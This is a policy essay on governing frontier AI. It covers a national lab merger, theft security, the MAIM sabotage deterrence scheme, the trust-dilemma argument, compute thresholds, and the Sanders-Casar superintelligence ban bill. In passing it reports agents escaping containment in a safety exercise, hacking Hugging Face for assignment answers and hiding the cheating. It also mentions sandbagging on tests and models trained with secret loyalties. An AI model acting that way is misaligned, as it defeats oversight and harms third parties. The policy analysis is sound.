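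Some critics of the Forethought note argue that merging the labs would slow AI progress greatly, and that this is the best reason to do it. They cite fusion power, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s but progress became very slow after the field centralised. Others reply that fusion was simply hard, and that the difficulty led to centralisation. The critics reject the Manhattan Project as a counterexample because there had been so little Western work on a bomb that there was almost nothing to merge.

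A slow project would give safety researchers more time before AGI arrives. But it could not produce the larger lead that Aschenbrenner wants, so a supporter of a single project has to choose between these two arguments. The displacement objection applies here too, because the slowdown would help only if foreign labs did not use the time to overtake the project.

### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer support from the intelligence agencies. If several labs have models of similar ability, a thief only needs to break into the one with the weakest protection, and a merger would remove the weaker targets.

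A single project would also be a much more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a national project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of organisations, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than a few small ones. The government could instead provide strong security to several labs, or require it as a condition of doing business, and the labs would have a strong commercial reason to comply.

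They conclude that the weights of a single project would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder to steal them. The extra effort matters less for ordinary criminals and weaker states, which may be unable to get in however hard they try. China has the skill and money to respond to better defences with a bigger effort. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. Soviet spying at Los Alamos offers some support for this.

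### Who would control the project

Several labs can watch one another. If the managers of one lab misused their most advanced model, engineers at another would have the skill to notice and a commercial reason to speak up. With one project, fewer outsiders could detect "secret loyalties", Hadshar and Davidson's term for when a model has been trained to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

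Competition also widens access to AI. A lab has to sell its best models because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, so businesses, universities and the public get capabilities close to the labs' own. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several labs would, because the president would not have to divide limited time among them. There would be fewer independent centres of power, and a small group with sole use of very capable AI would find it easier to seize control of the country. AI might also let such a group stay in power permanently, since it could do much of the work that past rulers needed willing soldiers and officials to do.

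The government could design the project to reduce these risks. It could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, publish the project's own risk assessments, and forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. In one version, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and private companies would do everything else. Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features would also help.

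However, a government can reverse any of these measures. A lab with competitors has to sell its models to survive, whereas a national project would share its models only as long as its rules required it to. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become very powerful, and they have not seen a convincing answer.

They list several ways their verdict could be wrong. It might be impossible to protect several labs well enough, or to regulate the race among them. China might lack the chips to speed up, in which case a merger would increase the American lead. The likelihood of an AI takeover matters most. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than what they say many people estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent should care more about racing and less about which humans hold power, because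 in many of the worst outcomes no humans would hold power.

They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. A well-run national project would be better than several poorly regulated labs, and well-regulated labs would be better than a badly run national project. Both good versions depend on a competent government, so a country that could not regulate several labs well would probably not run one project well either.

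### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Other countries might respond to an American project by attacking it, not only by speeding up their own work or stealing from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

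Their argument has three premises. First, a country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other, possibly by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Second, its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. Third, the rivals could stop the project in time, because AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most labs have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The conclusion is that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke sabotage or war before it delivered any advantage.

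TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, tests American readers' intuitions by supposing that Beijing has taken the lead and is close to AI that can improve itself. Few people in Washington would then recommend waiting to see what China did with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can turn this threat into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM would work as follows:

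1. Each country watches the other's most advanced projects, at first through spying.
2. The countries tell each other which activities they would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human involvement.
3. If a rival approaches that line, a country starts with covert sabotage of the project. It then moves to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and only afterwards considers missile strikes.
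4. Since both sides expect this, neither attempts a recursion alone.
5. Over time, agreed inspections and checks on the location of chips replace much of the spying.

The scheme works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so its supporters want countries to avoid protecting data centres in ways a rival could see as preparation for a bid for dominance. The Harris brothers recommend almost the opposite, a project that can withstand theft and sabotage.

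Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a response. They also question whether superintelligence would bring domination, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote, could steal a model, and could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate. Sabotage might also be too dangerous to attempt. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

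In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who examines what deterrence would require in *Refining MAIM*, has argued that recursive self-improvement by AI might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. He also thinks sabotage is too weak a punishment, because a country that loses its project this way is not much worse off than one that gave it up voluntarily.

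Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. No country has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has defined exactly what would trigger American retaliation. They also say that MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until countries can agree on inspections, and that a rival that insisted on going ahead would have to divert money from research to defence. They argue that the danger of war comes from the race and would exist without their scheme.

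They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Iran could not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) could lead a government to take a similar risk.

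Two of those three philosophers had already examined deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). They consider it promising but expect it to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. They also warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

If these objections are right and China would not dare to sabotage an American project, MAIM cannot restrain the United States, but the project also carries less risk of war, which weakens the case against it. That case requires only a substantial chance that a frightened rival would attack, however, even if MAIM is unreliable.

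In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack or a rival's breakthrough. They take the idea from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country with many labs and data centres is probably better placed to do this than one with its best researchers and chips in a single project.

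### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without needing a deterrence scheme. It accepts two assumptions made by people who want to race and argues that these assumptions make racing unwise. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival.

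On those assumptions, a rival has strong reason to interfere with an American project. It may attack if it can't erase the American lead by stealing the research. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, none attractive. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would give it away. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

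If the project survived, it would face a greater danger of losing control of its own AI. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for other countries to catch up or respond. Researchers would then have very little time to work out how to control it, and an uncontrolled system would, by assumption, be stronger than any army. If the researchers did keep control, the few people in charge of the project would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

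Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
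| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With numbers like these, even far from perfect inspections could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

The argument depends entirely on these numbers, however. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Another example in the same paper shows how easily this can happen. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only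 about national survival will continue, because a 10 percent risk is lower than a 20 percent one, even though it thinks China will probably hold back.

The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, which would make both a preventive war and an agreement to hold back less likely. If AI improves gradually, no country may gain a decisive advantage, but a government could still want to lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman argue against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, not against seeking a lead for those reasons.

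### State power and private power

People with little interest in superintelligence also worry about concentrated power at home. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that state control would harm competition, innovation, free speech and freedom in general. His argument covers both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, in which he includes government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. Both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

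Thierer sees markets as a way of discovering what works. Many firms try different ideas, customers choose among them, and unsuccessful firms close. Under state control, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, with no comparable way to find out that they were wrong. The Manhattan Project's neglect of the centrifuge is an example of the kind of mistake he means. He would deal with the risks of AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

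Thierer's argument about innovation will not persuade someone who wants AI to advance more slowly. His argument about freedom is stronger, since people increasingly get information from AI systems, and a government that owned those systems could influence the information they give the public. A partial, non-voting stake would give the government much less influence than full ownership, so his case is weaker against proposals for that kind of stake.

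The main reply is that private companies can also concentrate power, and voters cannot remove their chief executives. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the leading lab could automate its research, pull far ahead of the others and gain a decisive advantage over everyone, including the government. Keeping the labs private could then still lead to a single project, run by a company.

Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could prevent this. A government could supervise how the leading lab trains and uses its models, require it to sell cheap access to systems close to its best, or make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. They also doubt that rising costs will leave room for only one lab. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two labs can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages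 monopoly. But the regulations they propose need a state strong enough to impose them on very powerful companies. Thierer's preference for general rules over ownership fits this approach better than his hostility to top-down control does.

### Which claims rest on evidence

The claims about secrecy and momentum have the best historical support, which comes from the Manhattan Project. Current evidence also supports some of the claims about sabotage, since large data centres are visible and the US government has publicly linked cyberattacks to nuclear retaliation.

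There is much less evidence that rivals would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. Real leaders would probably be more cautious than the players, who did not risk an actual nuclear war.

Most of the remaining arguments are based on reasoning alone. Nobody has merged several frontier labs, so there is no record of whether a merger speeds up or slows down AI development, or how China responds. The larger-lead paradox, the risk of an AI-assisted coup and the payoffs in the trust dilemma all depend on assumptions about systems that do not exist yet. Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects rests on the same kind of reasoning, and their estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10 percent is a judgement rather than the result of a model.

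## What would a ban on large models have to forbid?

A government that trusts neither competing companies nor a national project with superintelligence could ban its development. The law would have to define the offence precisely, because a court could not convict a lab for building something "too advanced". Lawmakers and campaigners have defined what to ban by the compute used to train a model, by what the model can do, and by what its developers intend to build.

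### Counting training compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a lab knows before it starts whether a training run will cross it. Engineers estimate the compute with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

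A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 35 days. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would make this run illegal, but the lab could comply by using a fifth less text, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. (Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. In that case N counts only the ones in use, so a very large model can need surprisingly little compute.)

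Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A compute ceiling would stop a huge but harmless model and allow a small one that was good at designing pathogens. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with this by setting a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower one of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Under that order, which President Trump later revoked, a developer that crossed the threshold only had to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Neither measure made large models illegal. A badly placed threshold would matter more in a ban, where it could end harmless research or permit a dangerous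 model, than in a reporting rule, where it creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, for example through better training data. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A capability that once took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below a 10²⁶ ceiling after about two months. After two years the compute needed would have halved three times, to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would fall below a 10²⁵ ceiling after almost two and a half years.

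The eight-month figure is an assumption taken from a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and gave a range of 5 to 14 months. At either end of that range, the compute needed for the capability in the example would still fall below 10²⁶ FLOP within two years.

In November 2026 the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was contributing to the research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR did not measure compute efficiency, but if efficiency gains had also doubled in speed, the capability would need less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the past efficiency gain appears only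 in very large training runs. If they are right, developers limited to small runs would improve more slowly, and a low ceiling would stay effective for longer than these figures suggest.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems, weakens compute thresholds further. Much of the compute goes into producing the model's attempts, which the formula above leaves out. California's SB 53 counts this later training towards a model's total, and the EU act also counts compute used to generate artificial training data. A law that counted only the initial run would let a lab take a model just under the ceiling, or an open-weight model released before the ban, and make it much more capable. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a similar gap if the law ignores the compute that went into the stronger model.

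A model can also do better when its user runs it with more compute, either by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. Writing one token takes about 2N operations. The model in the example could write 6 × 10¹³ tokens with the compute that went into training it, three times as much text as it learned from. A training threshold does not cover the compute used to run a model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The danger in such a case depends partly on how many copies are running. A government could limit the number of copies too, but that would affect ordinary customers who use AI heavily.

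Lawmakers could keep lowering the ceiling to offset these gains, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the ban and require supervision of more of the chips already in use.

### Testing capabilities or judging intentions

A ban based on capabilities would target what people fear. It would cover a small model that can help make a biological weapon, but not a large one that only forecasts the weather. The government would need its own testers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

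If a ban forbids certain abilities, regulators can't test for them until a model exists. By then, the lab may have already made what the law was meant to prevent, and a thief could copy it. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring tests at intervals during training. A poor score still wouldn't prove that a model is safe, because someone may later get more out of it with better instructions or tools. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Many dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, also have good uses.

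A ban on intending to build superintelligence could apply to a lab from its first day, however little compute it uses. It would also leave existing products legal, which may explain why "no superintelligence" attracts more people than a numerical limit does. But labs train general models and find out afterwards what they can do, so a lab could approach superintelligence while honestly describing its next model as a better programming assistant. A prosecutor would need internal plans, messages or testimony to prove that the lab intended to build superintelligence. Several companies now say that superintelligence is their goal, but they would presumably stop saying so if that goal became a crime.

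A rule based on intention would be most useful against deliberate evasion, such as splitting one project into several training runs that each stay below a compute ceiling. But it would give an honest engineer little guidance about which run to cancel.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a compute threshold with bans on particular capabilities. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

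The American bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), sets a lower bar. It includes systems that only match people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The difference matters because some people would say that today's best models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

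The bill also forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even for use inside a company. The term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and having any one of them is enough. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

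The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The EU requires tests and reports at this level, not a pause. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, so the pause would affect many more developers than the few at the frontier.

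After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. A new board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

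The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the bill's supporters, but Fortune thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he would probably veto a ban. The bill had not passed by early December and will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. The new bill would need to define that term, which the September bill uses once and never explains, according to Reason.

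### Objections to the bill

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both traits are on the bill's list. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to hide their cheating, which a court could treat as deceiving humans. If the sponsors are right about what these models can do, their bill would permanently outlaw many of them, not just pause their development. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits could be guilty of possessing it.

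Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, so narrow medical models could well remain legal. General models would be less likely to, because a model that is very good at programming almost inevitably speeds up AI research. Congress could make the rule clearer by setting a numerical threshold, for example by forbidding AI that performs a stated share of a lab's research without human direction, though that share would be hard to measure.

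The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could face prison for ignoring an obvious risk that a model would gain a forbidden trait. This would stop labs from avoiding liability by not testing. But researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, so juries would have little expert agreement to guide them in deciding how much risk was too much.

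Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments ban private stocks of nerve gas before anyone uses them, and punishing people afterwards is no use if the harm is the loss of human control. But the comparison with nerve gas works only if the forbidden traits really do lead towards such a disaster, and "could lead to" is a low standard of proof.

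ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, stresses that a ban would slow medical and scientific progress, lower productivity and raise prices for families. These losses are real, but whether they outweigh the danger depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Others, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, because the work might move abroad.

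### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

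The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That limit was easy to understand but would have been difficult to enforce, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute and the letter gave no way to compare two models that were good at different things.

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement contained no compute threshold or list of forbidden abilities. That probably helped such different people to agree, but some critics said that advocates of a ban must be able to say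 which systems they would prohibit. The Sanders-Casar bill is one attempt to do so, although its ban on superintelligence is permanent, with no clause for lifting it if scientists and the public change their minds.

A month after the statement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people knew how to make it safe. MIRI argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, but adds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would call for action.

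MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, so that countries could not improve existing models without restriction. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and an international body could monitor them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

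| Measure | Where the line is | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, security and reporting duties |
| Pause letter of 2023 | "More powerful than GPT-4" | A pause of at least six months |
| Statement of 2025 | Superintelligence | Prohibition until science and the public support it |
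| Sanders-Casar bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | A pause, then charters and approvals |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence or one precursor trait | Permanent prohibition |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Prohibition |

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times MIRI's ceiling. The draft would therefore forbid a new training run of that size. The low ceiling leaves room for error. If compute needs halve every eight months, it would take more than four and a half years before the capability in the earlier example could be trained with less compute than the ceiling.

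Besides setting a low ceiling, MIRI's draft restricts research that would make AI training more efficient, to counter the falling cost of a given capability. This may be the draft's most demanding requirement. Governments can count chips, but to enforce a research ban they would have to examine papers, software and conversations between scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government comparable authority over nuclear ideas when the field was small and most of its scientists worked for the state. Far more people now know how to do AI research, and many of them work outside large labs.

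### Who would see a forbidden training run?

Within one country, the largest training runs are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 120,000 American homes. The electricity company, the local planning office, the chip supplier and the lenders all know about it. Few companies can afford such a cluster, and those that can have shareholders and other products to protect, and executives who would not want to risk prison by breaking a ban.

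Outsiders can see that a data centre exists but usually not what its chips are doing. The operator can tell more, because in a large training run thousands of chips constantly exchange results and their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas chips serving customers work more independently. Training by reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does for customers.

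An agency enforcing the ban would need access to company records. It could require chip owners to register their clusters and cloud companies to report anyone who rented enough capacity for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could then compare a lab's declared work with its computer logs and electricity bills. Thezvi's *RTFB* reviews a 2024 model bill that contained many such measures, including permits, hardware monitoring and reporting, a dedicated federal office and emergency powers.

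A smaller cluster is much easier to overlook. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 chips and more than nine months on 1,000, but the smaller cluster needs only about 1.5 megawatts, which would not look unusual in an ordinary commercial building. A developer could also divide the work among several sites or cloud accounts so that each stayed below the reporting level, though slow connections between sites would make training less efficient. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips could complete an illegal run in a month, so a government could not depend on spotting large buildings. It would have to track chips from the time of sale, including the millions that companies already own.

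Staff may be a better source of information than electricity bills. Many people work on a large training run, and any of them could report it if the law protected them from dismissal. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on funding would also make banks and investors ask questions before paying for chips. These checks would work less well against a small, committed group that owned its hardware and started with an open-weight model.

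Capability rules require inspectors to have much more access to the models. They would need to test systems that a lab uses only internally, as the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would, and check that the lab had shown them its most capable one. Copies of a model saved earlier in training would help them establish when a forbidden ability appeared and whether staff had ignored it.

Some of the technology for checking compute use still has to be developed. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, lead a consortium with industry to build and test verification tools. The consortium would set up hardware test sites and coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center", which could also help countries check one another's compliance with a treaty.

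Sanders had earlier proposed a ban that would be much easier to police. His AI Data Center Moratorium Act, proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. An inspector can recognise a building site without knowing how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. But companies could keep training on the chips they already have, and do more with them as efficiency improved.

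## When one country restricts a technology, does the work move elsewhere?

A national ban does not bind developers abroad, even if the government enforces it perfectly at home. In September 2026, President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used this as a reason for the US government not to halt or slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later, Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and so endanger national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium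 on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

### The four claims behind the argument

The displacement argument combines four claims:

1. The restriction slows developers in the leading country.
2. Other countries do not adopt a similar restriction.
3. Developers in those countries have the means to continue.
4. Those developers are less careful.

If the first three claims are true, the lead would shift abroad. Johnson argued only that far, which is enough for someone who cares mainly about American power. Someone who opposes a restriction because it would make the world less safe also needs the fourth claim to be true. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent. But they probably aren't independent, because a government that badly wants to catch up is both less likely to copy the restriction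 and more likely to cut corners, so the real chance could be higher.

Johnson weakened his case by adding that AI companies should slow down if they want to, because a voluntary slowdown would give up the same advantage as a compulsory one. His objection may be to compulsion rather than to the loss of that advantage.

Amodei took the problem more seriously, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese labs that distil American models, which would weaken the third claim by removing some of the means to continue. But the same measures make the second claim more likely to hold. A government has little reason to slow down if it believes that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", as the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua put it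 in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

An agreement would counter the second claim. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for one covering basic inspections and safety standards, Roll Call reports. Johnson rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but expected Trump and President Xi to make commitments to each other.

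Nobody has yet stopped frontier AI work in any country, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would move elsewhere. But governments have restricted other technologies, and researchers have measured where some of the restricted work went.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining shows how quickly work can move when a country bans it. Miners' computers confirm Bitcoin payments by competing to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. China had more of these computers than any other country when its government banned mining in June 2021. The network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second (57 billion billion guesses at the puzzle) by the end of that month, but it recovered to 194 by late December and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

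The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates where mining computers were located, using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings.

| Country | Share in August 2021 | Share in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | About 0 | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

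The American share had been 21.8 percent in June 2021, so it rose steeply in the two months after the ban. It had already doubled in the first half of the year, mostly before the crackdown, so the ban explains only part of the growth. Kazakhstan also gained, until power cuts and an internet shutdown forced its miners to stop for a time. Russia had cheap energy and a border with China but lost capacity, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining too. Owners of expensive machines apparently wanted both low electricity prices and a government that would leave them alone.

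China's reported share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, and at first hid their location behind foreign proxy servers. Miners elsewhere seem to hide their location too, since the data placed 3 percent of the network in Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. The August figures therefore overstate how much work had left China.

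Bitcoin mining has continued illegally in China since the 2021 ban. According to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, the country had about 14 percent of the world total at the end of October 2025, as miners took advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction. Bitcoin News ranks China third, behind the United States and Russia, and reports that many miners had moved their machines to remote areas where enforcement was weaker. The ban ended China's lead without stopping mining there, which is a poor result whether the government wanted to keep the lead or end the activity.

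The fourth claim has a rough equivalent here, because Beijing imposed the ban partly to save energy. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42 to 25 percent as miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. By that measure, the work moved to less careful places.

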